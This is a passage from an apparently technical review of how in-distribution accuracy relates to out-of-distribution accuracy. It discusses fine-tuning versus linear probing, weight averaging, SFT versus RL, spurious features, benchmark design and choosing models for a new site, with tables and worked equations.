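| CIFAR-10 to STL-10, same classes from another source | 97.3% | 91.8% | 82.4% | 85.1% |
| Animals to other subtypes, such as black to polar bears | 97.1% | 96.5% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 56.5% | 49.1% | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| ImageNet to artistic renditions | 81.7% | 79.7% | 52.4% | 70.6% |
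| Sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings | 84.5% | 89.4% | 55.5% | 79.7% |
| Average over the whole study | 85.1% | 82.9% | 59.3% | 66.2% |

On seven of the ten shifts, full fine-tuning had higher ID accuracy but lower OOD accuracy than probing. It had higher accuracy on both measures for the two close replicas, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2. For the sketches, probing was better on both, so choosing by ID accuracy would have led to the right method. That shift also has the largest OOD gap, and excluding it reduces fine-tuning's average OOD deficit from 6.9 to 5.0 points.

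The networks in the satellite study were trained on data from only one continent and tested on data from others, which may explain why the result looks inconsistent with the near-perfect linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

### How a random last layer distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain the loss of robustness with a network of two linear layers. The lower layer B turns an input x into features Bx, and the last layer v turns those into a prediction, v·Bx. Pretraining has given B good features, but v starts at zero or at random values. Gradient descent then reduces the squared error on the training data in very small steps.

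Each row of an update to B is a linear combination of the training inputs, so no update can change Bu if the direction u is orthogonal to all of them. Full fine-tuning therefore changes the features in directions the task data cover and leaves the rest unchanged. Every input passes through the same last layer, which has adapted to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

For example, suppose each input is a pair of numbers, the right answer is their sum, and the pretrained layer already computes it, so B = (1, 1) and v should be 1. In the training data the second number is always zero. Probing learns v = 1 and is right everywhere. Full fine-tuning adjusts v and the first entry of B, b₁, until their product is 1. Small gradient steps keep v² − b₁² constant, which determines where they end up:

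| Starting v | Final v | Final B | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | (1.27, 1) | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | (0.55, 1) | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1, from probing | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The right answer is 1 for both inputs. All three networks fit the training data perfectly, but only the last gets the second number right. Stopping early would not help, because v never rises above 0.79 when it starts at 0.

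The general theorem gives a lower bound on OOD error at every moment of fine-tuning:

√(OOD error) ≥ √s · [ (c / √k) · min(φ, φ² / |w|) / (1 + |w|)² − ε ]

Here φ is the starting error of the last layer, ε is the error of the pretrained features, |w| is the length of the true weights, and k is the number of features. The smallest mean square of the OOD data in any direction is s, and c measures how far the pretrained features extend into directions the training data lack. The bound is above zero when the features are good and the last layer starts far from its best values. When the features are poor, the bound is uninformative, and full fine-tuning may do better because it can repair them. This also explains why full fine-tuning has higher ID accuracy, since probing cannot correct errors in the features.

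### Probing first

The theory suggests training only the last layer first, then fine-tuning the whole network. Fine-tuning then starts with the last layer near its best values, so the features need to change less. Across the study, this two-step method averaged 85.7% ID accuracy and 68.9% OOD accuracy, both higher than with last-layer training alone or full fine-tuning alone.

Two checks support the explanation. Even when Kumar and colleagues used OOD accuracy to choose the settings and the stopping point, full fine-tuning averaged only 61.3% OOD, against 67.1% for probing. When they used weaker pretrained features for the animal task, full fine-tuning beat probing both ID (96% against 92%) and OOD (71% against 66%).

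Direct measurements of the features match the theory less closely. Full fine-tuning on the animal task moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The theory correctly predicts a larger change for ID images, but the difference of about 13% is much smaller than in the linear example, presumably because real OOD images share many directions with the training images. Probing before fine-tuning reduced both distances to about 0.001.

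Poor initialization of the last layer can't fully explain the loss of robustness either. Wortsman and colleagues started full fine-tuning from CLIP's zero-shot last layer, which already gave 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet, and the model still lost accuracy on four of the five shifts.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite ranking. Across six training domains, including infographics and quick doodles, linear probing had the lowest OOD accuracy of seven methods (61%) and full fine-tuning the highest (73%). This may be another case of pretrained features that don't suit the task, since doodles look very different from ordinary photographs. Whether linear probing is more robust than full fine-tuning seems to depend on the pretrained model and the task data.

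### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no further training, called WiSE-FT. It averages each weight of the zero-shot model, θ₀, with the same weight in the fine-tuned model, θ₁:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

At α = 0 this is the zero-shot model, and at α = 1 the fully fine-tuned one. As α rises from 0, both accuracies rise at first. Accuracy under shift then peaks and falls, while ImageNet accuracy stays high:

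| Mixing weight α | ImageNet | Average of all five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| 1 | 86.2% | 68.6% |

Choosing between the two models by coin toss for each image would give 81.4% ID accuracy and 71.0% OOD accuracy. The averaged model beats both figures by more than 5 points, and it also beats each original model on both measures. Most of the OOD accuracy lost in fine-tuning is therefore avoidable, because averaging the two models produces a network with high ID and OOD accuracy.

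Some trade-off remains, because increasing the fine-tuned model's weight past the peak of the curve lowers accuracy under shift. But α = 0.5 was close to the best value in most experiments, which helps teams that have no shifted data to tune on. Averaging also helped on the satellite and camera-trap images, where the zero-shot model scored below 30%. Under shift, the averaged model beat the fine-tuned model by 3.5 points on the satellite images and 6.2 points on the camera-trap images.

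It is easiest to see why averaging works when the two models differ only in the last layer, because averaging their weights is then the same as averaging their class scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model's scores were more decisive on most shifted images, while the fine-tuned model's scores were more decisive on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow the more accurate model in each case. This argument does not apply exactly when all the layers differ. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starts usually produces a useless network, and it is still unclear why a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version combine so well.

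*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models that solve mathematics problems. The goal is to keep both the variety of answers a model gives early in fine-tuning and the accuracy it reaches later.

### Whether larger pretraining sets protect a model

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, found that models pretrained on more data lost more robustness during fine-tuning, even though more pretraining data had raised the peak of effective robustness. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight OOD test sets for ImageNet. They fine-tune a model on one of the eight, measure how its accuracy on the other seven changes, and repeat this for each set. The table shows the average change for one architecture, in percentage points. All four models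 had also trained on ImageNet before this fine-tuning.

| First pretraining data | OOD accuracy before | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, over 1 million images | 42.7% | +1.3 | +0.7 | +3.6 |
| ImageNet-21K, 14 million | 57.8% | −5.5 | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data, 400 million | 60.6% | −38.0 | −2.0 | −18.1 |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion | 61.5% | −38.1 | −2.0 | −21.6 |

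After full fine-tuning, the two models with the most pretraining data did worse than the one pretrained only on ImageNet. Probing before fine-tuning barely helped these two models, and they still lost about 37 points.

Much of the collapse depends on the training recipe. With a different optimiser (AdamW) and a much smaller learning rate, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1, though it and the OpenAI model were still the two least robust. The size of the fine-tuning set also matters. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on small subsets of ImageNet, its accuracy fell on both the ImageNet validation images and the shifted ones. An ordinary ID test would reveal this general damage to the network. The trade-off in the CLIP experiments is harder to notice because ID accuracy improves.

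The strongest evidence that scale itself causes the loss comes from CLIP models of one architecture. Models pretrained on 100 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images lost 7.3, 23.8 and 33.0 points, respectively, after fine-tuning with the harsher recipe. These results are a good reason to retest a large model after fine-tuning, but they do not show that a team should start from a smaller one.

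### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers of language models face a similar choice between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). SFT trains a model to reproduce example answers. In RL, the model produces its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared them on two tasks whose rules they could change. In a card game, the model has to combine four cards into a sum that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test, and the prompt states the rule each time. In a navigation task, the training commands are compass directions and the OOD commands are turns such as "left". Both methods started from the same 11-billion-parameter model, which had already had some SFT, and used equal computation. These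 are their OOD results, as success rates for the card game and accuracy per step for navigation:

| Task | Shared start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL gained only a few points on the card game, so the gap between RL and SFT there comes mostly from SFT's decline. RL also needed some SFT first, because the base model's answers were otherwise too disorganised to earn rewards. After too much SFT, however, RL could not restore OOD performance.

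Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and traced it to the prompts. The rule never changed in training, so a model could ignore it and still answer correctly, which is another case of underspecification. They tested this by stating a new rule in the prompt but scoring the answers by the old one. In most cases, the models succeeded almost as often as on the ID test, so they could still do the task but were not following the new rule.

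Varying the rule during training fixed most of the problem without lowering ID performance much. For harder puzzles, Lin and colleagues also added worked reasoning to the example answers, and the combination matched or beat RL. However, the worked reasoning came from a model they had first trained with RL on the same tasks, which makes the comparison less clean.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of the amount of data in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. RL raised its average score from 42.7 to 50.9 on mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the other tasks. SFT on one correct solution per problem from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached about 50 on mathematics but did worse than RL on the other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the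 SFT model scored 1.1 and the RL model scored 45.7. Guessing would score higher than the SFT model did, so it probably failed to give answers in the expected form.

However, RL had used eight attempts per problem and SFT only one. When trained on as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, SFT came close to RL on the other tasks. When trained on as many attempts as RL had used, including about 98,000 wrong ones, SFT did about as well as RL, and when trained on a mixture of solutions from different sources, it did better. The result shows that SFT can pass on broad skills when the examples contain them. It doesn't show that a developer could have skipped RL, because 90% of the solutions in the mixture came from the RL-trained model.

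Other recent work also attributes SFT's poor results more to training conditions than to the method. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that these results may reflect unfavourable conditions instead of an inherent limit. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL has an advantage in models that handle images and text, but tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, not whether it gains new ones that transfer. CLIP's losses on sketches are a failure to keep old abilities, while Hou and colleagues mainly measured gains over the base model, so neither result settles what happens in the other case.

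## What the failing shifts have in common and where they differ

What CLIP lost in fine-tuning depended on both the shift and how developers trained the model. The results in the other cases also depended on both, so the table below lists how the models differed and how the data changed.

| Case | Pattern | What changed | What happened to the feature | What differed between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
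| Coloured digits | Falling with much label noise, rising without it | Link between colour and label | Reversed | Training method, network width |
| Birds and faces | Falling or curved | Shares of the groups | Misleading in the rare groups | Training method, settings, training length |
| Tissue slides | Wide scatter, falling within one network | Hospital, mainly stain colour | Unknown, probably vanished | Architecture, seed, training length |
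| Wildlife cameras | Rising over many sites, no clear trend between single sites | Background, species mix | Vanished | Architecture, pretraining, weight decay |
| Language inference | Vertical across seeds, falling across training methods | Kind of sentence pair | Misleading on half the pairs | Seed or training data |
| Image noise | Loose scatter | Random values added to pixels | Drowned by noise | Architecture, training settings |
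| Chest X-rays | Rising overall, falling on a large subset | Hospital, perhaps labelling practice | Unknown | Architecture, training settings |
| Tabular data | Anything from a clear line to none | Mostly the input-label relation | New meaning, sometimes because of a missing column | Algorithm, settings |
| Fine-tuned models | Rising on close replicas, falling on several other shifts | Style and setting of the pictures | Useful features distorted | Method and amount of fine-tuning |

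### One explanation for several patterns

In most rows, the models differ in how much they rely on a feature that helps on the ID data but not after the shift. Whether this produces a falling line depends on what else differs between them. Suppose each model has a general quality g, which helps equally on both test sets, and a reliance w on the feature. Each unit of reliance adds p points of ID accuracy and costs h points of OOD accuracy:

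ID accuracy = g + pw

OOD accuracy = g − hw

If quality and reliance vary independently, the covariance of the two accuracies is

Var(g) − p · h · Var(w)

Differences in quality push the trend up, and differences in reliance push it down. In the following example h is 0.5 and w has a standard deviation of 10 units throughout, so the shift is equally harmful in every row:

| Models compared | Standard deviation of g | p | Correlation |
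|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and strong models together | 5 points | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Models of similar quality | 1 point | 0.1 | −0.55 |
| Seeds of one model, with no ID gain from the feature | 0.1 points | 0 | 0.02 |

One shift can therefore produce a rising trend, a falling trend or a vertical band, depending on which models a researcher plots.

Teney and colleagues found a real-world example in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that models classify as toxic or not. In the training data, comments on some topics, such as religion or gender, are labeled toxic more often, and the OOD measure is worst-group accuracy. When they trained only a last layer on a frozen language model, the model with the best average accuracy was also nearly the best on the worst group. When they fine-tuned the whole model on the same comments, with the same groups, average and worst-group accuracy usually peaked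 at different epochs, and the trade-off between them was more pronounced.

### A linear model where one feature does the damage

Teney and colleagues also prove that an added spurious feature can lower ID loss and raise OOD loss even in linear regression. The simplest case needs only one such feature. Let y be the number to predict. The core features predict a part c of it, which leaves an error e with variance r. This relation is the same in both data sets. The spurious feature is a noisy copy of the answer:

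y = c + e

s = y + noise

The noise has variance a in the ID data and b in the OOD data. A model that uses only the core features predicts c, and its mean squared error is r on both.

A model that also uses s finds the best weight for the ID data, k:

prediction = (1 − k)c + ks, with k = r / (r + a)

Its prediction error is (1 − k)e − k · noise, which gives these losses:

ID loss = ra / (r + a)

OOD loss = (a²r + r²b) / (r + a)²

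The ID loss is always below r, so the extra feature always helps there. The OOD loss is above r exactly when b > r + 2a. Subtracting r from the OOD loss and rearranging shows where this condition comes from:

change in OOD loss = r²(b − a)² / [(r + a)²(r + b)] − r² / (r + b)

The subtracted term is the amount s could reduce the OOD loss if the model gave it the right weight for the OOD data. The other term is the extra loss from keeping the weight that suited the ID data, and it grows with the change in noise. The general theorem contains the same extra-loss term but allows any number of features already in the model. It assumes that the change in noise is large enough for this extra loss to outweigh all the other effects. Without that assumption, adding the feature can improve both the ID and OOD losses.

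In the table, r = 1 and a = 0.25, and the weight on s varies across models. ERM would set this weight to 0.8.

| Weight on s | ID loss | OOD loss, small shift (b = 0.5) | OOD loss, large shift (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 2.60 |

Under the small shift, the model with the lowest ID loss is almost the best on the OOD data. Under the large shift, relying on s a little improves performance on both the ID and OOD data, but any further reliance improves only ID performance. For some of the tissue-slide networks, OOD performance also rose and then fell.

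In this model, the feature s still correlates with the label in the same direction after the shift, but it is too noisy for the weight it was given. Teney and colleagues define their OOD data by covariate shift, yet the relation between input and label changes in their model, since the best weight on s drops from 0.8 to 0.2 under the large shift.

The proof shows only that such cases can exist. In the published version of the paper, Teney and colleagues call this possibility "quite obvious", move the theorem to an appendix and base their argument on the experiments. They chose a linear model because a conflict between the two losses would be less surprising in a more complex one.

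### When a test set can reveal the problem

A model that ignores a spurious feature scores higher on a benchmark only if using that feature lowers OOD accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears.

In the coloured digits example, label noise means that shape predicts the label correctly for 75% of the pictures, while colour does so for 90% of those in one training set. If colour were right on 80% of the test pictures, a model that followed colour would beat one that followed shape on both sets, and the test would fail to expose the reliance on colour it was designed to detect. If colour were right on 50% or 10%, the model that followed shape would win on the test pictures. For models that follow one cue or the other, the ranking therefore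 flips only if colour's test accuracy falls below 75%, which can happen without its link to the label reversing.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) shows that results depend heavily on which sets a benchmark includes. With three sets of coloured digits, the baseline methods did badly only on the one where the correlation between colour and label was reversed. Adding a fourth set with the usual correlation left a large gap between worst-case and median accuracy, while adding a second reversed set made the gap much smaller.

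Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if its shifts do not harm models that use spurious features. Stanford HAI describes these as benchmarks where a model can use every correlation in the training data and still generalise well. Teney and colleagues instead call a training objective misspecified if it conflicts with OOD performance. The two uses are nearly opposite, because a shift for which ERM is misspecified in Teney and colleagues' sense can make a benchmark well specified in Salaudeen and colleagues' sense.

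Salaudeen and colleagues then audited data sets from two widely used collections, WILDS and DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed as a testbed for comparing training algorithms. Most of the audited data sets showed accuracy on the line. The few well-specified ones are listed in a catalogue, and Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for more in natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how features relate to labels. They also examined CivilComments and concluded that spurious correlations are a concern in text too.

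The audit could explain why *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* found that carefully implemented ERM matched or beat algorithms designed for distribution shift across DomainBed's seven data sets. If relying on spurious features doesn't lower accuracy under any of the shifts, discarding them won't help. This can't be the whole explanation, because Coloured MNIST is one of the seven, and every algorithm failed alike on its reversed set.

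Stanford HAI reports that the study advises preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This is a reasonable first filter, but the lack of a line does not prove that a benchmark is well specified. The points can also scatter because a test set has too few slides or because the ID test set is full of near-copies of training images. A researcher who chooses benchmarks only because they lack a line may therefore end up with noisy ones.

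A benchmark can still be useful when out-of-distribution accuracy tracks in-distribution accuracy over the whole test set. Reporting results separately for subsets like those Salaudeen and colleagues later found with OODSelect might be better than discarding the benchmark, provided that someone can say what the examples in each subset have in common.

### The dispute over how common harmful shifts are

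Wenzel and colleagues saw no trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy in any of their data pairs and recommended maximising ID accuracy. They also speculated that large pretrained models are unlikely to overfit to the new task, so reducing a model's capacity would be a poor way to make it more robust.

Teney and colleagues object to how studies choose their models. Studies usually vary the architecture, but different architectures often learn similar things and fail on similar examples. They also criticise a comparison by Angarano and colleagues, who trained every model for a fixed, large number of epochs and kept only those with the highest ID accuracy, so they could not have found a model with lower ID accuracy but greater robustness. Naganuma and colleagues later tried a wider range of training settings and found more varied relations between ID and OOD accuracy.

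Mania and Sra's explanation of linear trends, which Teney and colleagues summarise, helps show why the choice of models matters. It attributes the trends to two conditions: examples are about as likely to occur in one data set as in the other, and a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. If only model B is right on 3% of the ID examples and only model A is right on 1%, B leads by 2 points. If the shift changes only how common the examples are, A overtakes B only when the examples that favour A become more than three times as common relative to those that favour B. If A's share is 0.1% instead of 1%, the factor is thirty. A study of models that make similar mistakes will therefore rarely see a reversal, even under a fairly large shift.

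The evidence on the other side is thinner than "four out of five further data sets" suggests. Teney and colleagues picked the five without knowing what patterns they would find, which is a good safeguard, but they picked them from research on OOD generalisation, which tends to focus on troublesome shifts. The four also include the yearbook portraits, where the two accuracies mostly rose together, and CivilComments, where the trade-off was minimal when only the last layer was trained. Teney and colleagues say that the frequency is difficult to estimate. In their replies to reviewers, they argue that showing such cases exist is enough to stop people from assuming a positive correlation without checking.

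Salaudeen and colleagues instead criticise the choice of test data. They note that when out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy, researchers commonly take this as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. That does not follow if the benchmarks leave out such correlations.

Wenzel and colleagues' study still describes the usual case for ordinary fine-tuned networks on standard data, but it is little help in choosing between checkpoints of one training run. A single estimate of how often harmful shifts occur would not be very informative, because the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy depends on the models as well as the shift.

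Teney and colleagues doubt that more training data would make these cases rarer, because a larger sample from the same source keeps the same biased proportions.

### Where the explanation fits badly

The linear model also covers added image noise. Fine detail is a real property of the object, and noise doesn't reverse its relation to the label, but the feature in the linear model also only becomes noisier. With image noise, however, accuracy on the noisy images doesn't clearly fall as clean accuracy rises. Networks can reach the same clean accuracy while relying on fine detail to different degrees, so this reliance explains only part of the differences in clean accuracy. In the covariance formula, p is small or quality varies a lot, which produces scatter.

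Teney and colleagues also arrange the patterns by the size of the shift, in what they call an informal ordering: a rising line for mild shifts, then a vertical line or no clear trend, then a falling line, and finally a flat line near the bottom when nothing carries over. The table for the linear model supports this ordering for a single feature. However, the two kinds of noise that Miller and colleagues compared had similar magnitude, and only the isotropic kind broke the linear trend, so size alone does not determine the pattern. The bird data also fit the ordering poorly. Every group in the test set occurs in the training data, so the shift is mild by most standards, yet average and worst-group accuracy can move in opposite directions.

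The BERT runs that differed only in their seed fit just half of the explanation. They varied widely in how much they relied on shared words, but relying on them more did not measurably raise ID accuracy. Few MNLI pairs contradict this shortcut, so using it or avoiding it makes almost no difference to ID accuracy. A feature can therefore produce a vertical band, where models with similar ID accuracy have very different OOD accuracy, without raising ID accuracy, as long as it doesn't lower it.

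Fine-tuning departs further from the pattern. In Kumar and colleagues' two-number example, the network loses robustness by distorting good features rather than by picking up a misleading one. In tabular data, when a column such as language is missing, even the features one would call core can change in how they relate to the label, so a model that ignored every unstable column might have little left to use.

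### Classifiers that model the whole input

If out-of-distribution accuracy stops tracking in-distribution accuracy because classifiers rely on a few convenient features, a classifier that has to learn all the features should behave differently. The generative classifiers that did well on the tissue slides provide a test, because they pick the label that makes the whole input most probable. Ordinary classifiers, called discriminative, learn to predict the label directly.

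Li and colleagues compared the two kinds on five benchmarks. They trained every model from scratch and chose settings by ID accuracy, without using knowledge of the shift. The OOD columns give worst-group accuracy for the birds, faces and comments, accuracy in the worst region for the satellite images, and accuracy at the new hospital for the tissue slides.

| Benchmark | ID, ERM | ID, generative | OOD, ERM | OOD, generative | Generative models against the ordinary trend |
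|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% | On the same line |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% | On the same line |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% | Above it |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% | Above it |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% | Perhaps above it |

OOD accuracy improved on all five, but its relation to in-distribution accuracy changed on only two or three. The Waterbirds result is surprising because the benchmark has one of the clearest spurious features of any, yet the generative models lie on the same line as the others, only further up. One possible reason is that networks trained from scratch on fewer than 5,000 pictures recognise birds poorly, so better recognition raises both accuracies.

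On CelebA, the generative model's advantage depends on which discriminative model it is compared with. A discriminative network that Li and colleagues trained with balanced classes reached 68.9% on the worst group, almost the same as the generative model, and had a higher ID accuracy of 94.1%. The trends for the image benchmarks are also not directly comparable, because each discriminative dot is a separate training run, while the generative dots are checkpoints of a single run.

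The comments allow a cleaner test, since Li and colleagues could keep the architecture fixed and change only the training objective:

| What the model learns to predict | ID | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| The label from the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The text, and then the label from it | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The text from the label (generative) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Training a model to predict the text helps only when it has to predict the text from the label. Worst-group accuracy then rises by 26 points, while ID accuracy falls by nearly 12. Across these three objectives, worst-group accuracy rises steeply as ID accuracy falls, so choosing a model by ID accuracy would rule out the most robust one.

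Measurements during training support the proposed mechanism. In the discriminative model, the gradient (the signal used to update the network's weights) soon vanished on comments from the majority group and later faded on the minority too. In the generative model, it stayed about equally strong on both groups. Model size seems unlikely to explain the difference. The generative image model had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the standard ResNet-50, but larger ResNets did no better, and on the comments the generative model was smaller than the discriminative one.

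Li and colleagues also studied a simple case with one core feature, one spurious feature that is right 90% of the time, and more than a thousand noise features. When the core feature varied little around its class mean (a standard deviation of 0.15), a linear generative classifier gave the spurious feature almost no weight after only 16 examples. Logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, took thousands of examples to do the same. At a standard deviation of 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both ID and OOD data.

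Generative classifiers therefore favour consistent features, which are not always the core ones. In the training data for the coloured digits with 25% label noise, colour agrees with the label more consistently than shape does. A generative classifier would probably rely on colour there too, because nothing in the pooled training data indicates that colour's correlation with the label will reverse.

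## Judging a new shift before relying on in-distribution accuracy

Suppose a clinic must choose among twenty models that detect pneumonia on X-rays. It knows each model's ID accuracy and has several thousand unlabelled X-rays of its own. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rule based only on the original data can guarantee the best choice. For example, two models might give different answers for the same X-ray, and two sites might each have only copies of that X-ray. The first model could be right at one site and the second model at the other. A rule that uses only the original data can't distinguish the sites, so it can't guarantee the right choice at both.

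Real sites are less arbitrary than this, and a rule may work well for the shifts that occur in practice. But every rule depends on an assumption about the new site. Choosing by ID accuracy, for example, assumes that OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy.

### What selection by ID accuracy discards

If ID and OOD accuracy move in opposite directions, choosing by ID accuracy can discard the best models for the new site, along with the evidence that they were better. Suppose the ID accuracies of a team's models have a standard deviation of 3 points. OOD accuracy falls by 2 points on average for each extra point of ID accuracy, and other differences between the models add random variation with a standard deviation of 4 points. The correlation is then −0.83, which would be obvious on a scatter plot.

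If the team keeps only models with an ID accuracy between 98% and 99%, their ID accuracies have a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points. The trend then contributes 0.6 points of variation in OOD accuracy, while everything else contributes 4 points. The correlation shrinks to −0.14, and the team would need about 200 such models to distinguish it from zero. Teney and colleagues, who criticised the Spawrious study for this kind of selection, recommend tracking several measures during development, such as accuracy on more than one data source.

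Choosing between checkpoints with nearly equal ID accuracy can change accuracy on an unseen source. In each of 540 training runs, Liu and colleagues considered the saved checkpoints within half a point of the best validation accuracy and picked the one with the most reliable predicted probabilities on the training sources. In 264 runs, this was not the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Choosing it lowered accuracy on the unseen source in 118 of those runs, by at least one point in 76. However, average accuracy hardly changed on the two benchmarks they had not used to develop the rule.

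### Three ways to choose

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compares three selection rules in DomainBed, where one source in each data set plays the part of the new site and the others supply the training data:

- Pooled validation holds back some data from every training source and picks the model with the highest accuracy on all of it together. It assumes that the new source resembles the training sources.
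- Leave-one-source-out validation trains a model without one of the training sources, tests it on that source, and repeats this for each source. It picks the settings with the best average and retrains on all the sources. The assumption is that the new source differs from the training sources in much the same way as they differ from each other.
- Oracle selection uses labelled data from the new source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow 20 evaluations per algorithm and don't accept the result as a valid benchmark score, but it indicates whether training produced better models than the other rules picked.

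These are some of the OOD accuracies for ERM:

| Data | Pooled validation | Leave-one-source-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Average of all seven data sets | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |

The difference is much larger on the digits with reversed colours than it is on average. On those digits, IRM scored 10.1% with pooled validation and 65.2% with the oracle. Training had produced models that largely ignored colour, but they were not selected under pooled validation because they were less accurate on the familiar data.

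Leave-one-source-out validation did worst, although it looks more like real deployment. Most of its deficit comes from the coloured digits, probably because they have so few sources. When the new source is the one where colour is wrong on 10% of the pictures, the two training sources have it wrong on 20% and 90%. A model that learns to use colour on one of them scores only 10% or 20% on the other, while a model that has learned nothing scores 50%. This validation method therefore favours settings under which the model hardly learns. ERM's accuracy on the new source in this case was 46%.

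In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested a combination of the two rules. It keeps the 16 best of 64 settings by pooled validation, then picks the one with the best leave-one-source-out average after subtracting a penalty for uneven results. Zaveri developed the rule on two data sets, then tested it unchanged on 14 new sources from two other data sets. It beat pooled validation by 0.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0, but did worse on nine of the 14 sources. The differences ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one wildlife camera site to a loss of 4.3 points on pictures of one car's interior.

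Validation on the training sources can also miss good checkpoints within a single training run. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports that such validation captured only about 53% of the gain available from oracle selection in one setting and 26% in another.

Ranking by performance on the original data can still work well when the candidates differ a lot. In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) ranked six pretrained models for detecting pneumonia in an X-ray collection that none of them had seen in pretraining. They trained a small classifier on each model's features. The ranking on 7,506 held-out X-rays from the original source exactly matched the ranking on the new collection. With two smaller sources, the rank correlations were 0.83 and 0.94.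 For six models, 0.94 means that one adjacent pair swapped places. Part of the ranking was easy, because one candidate was the general-purpose CLIP, which came last as expected.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The clinic's unlabelled X-rays are useful too, because measuring the agreement between two models requires no labels. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy follows a line across neural networks, agreement follows a line with nearly the same slope and offset. Their simplest method uses this as follows:

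1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the ID data and on the unlabelled OOD data.
2. Put both shares on the probit scale and fit a line across the pairs.
3. Use that line to convert each model's ID accuracy into an estimate of its OOD accuracy.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of the ID data and 80% of the OOD data, and another agrees on 80% and 66%. On probit-scaled axes, the line through these points has a slope of about 1 and an offset of about −0.44. A model with 95% ID accuracy should then have OOD accuracy of about 89%.

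A refined version also uses each pair's own agreement. On the probit scale, let A₁ and A₂ be two models' ID accuracies and G their ID agreement, and let a prime mark the OOD values. If both lines have slope a and the same offset, then

(A₁′ + A₂′) / 2 = G′ + a · [(A₁ + A₂) / 2 − G]

Everything on the right can be calculated without OOD labels. With at least three models, there are enough of these equations to solve for each model's OOD accuracy. The last column gives the average error of this version:

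| Shifted data | R squared, accuracy | R squared, agreement | Error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.5 points |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 points |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 points |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 points |

Agreement can therefore also serve as a check. If the pairs do not fall on a line, the clinic has reason to distrust both the estimates and the ranking by ID accuracy. This check would have given a correct warning for the tissue slides.

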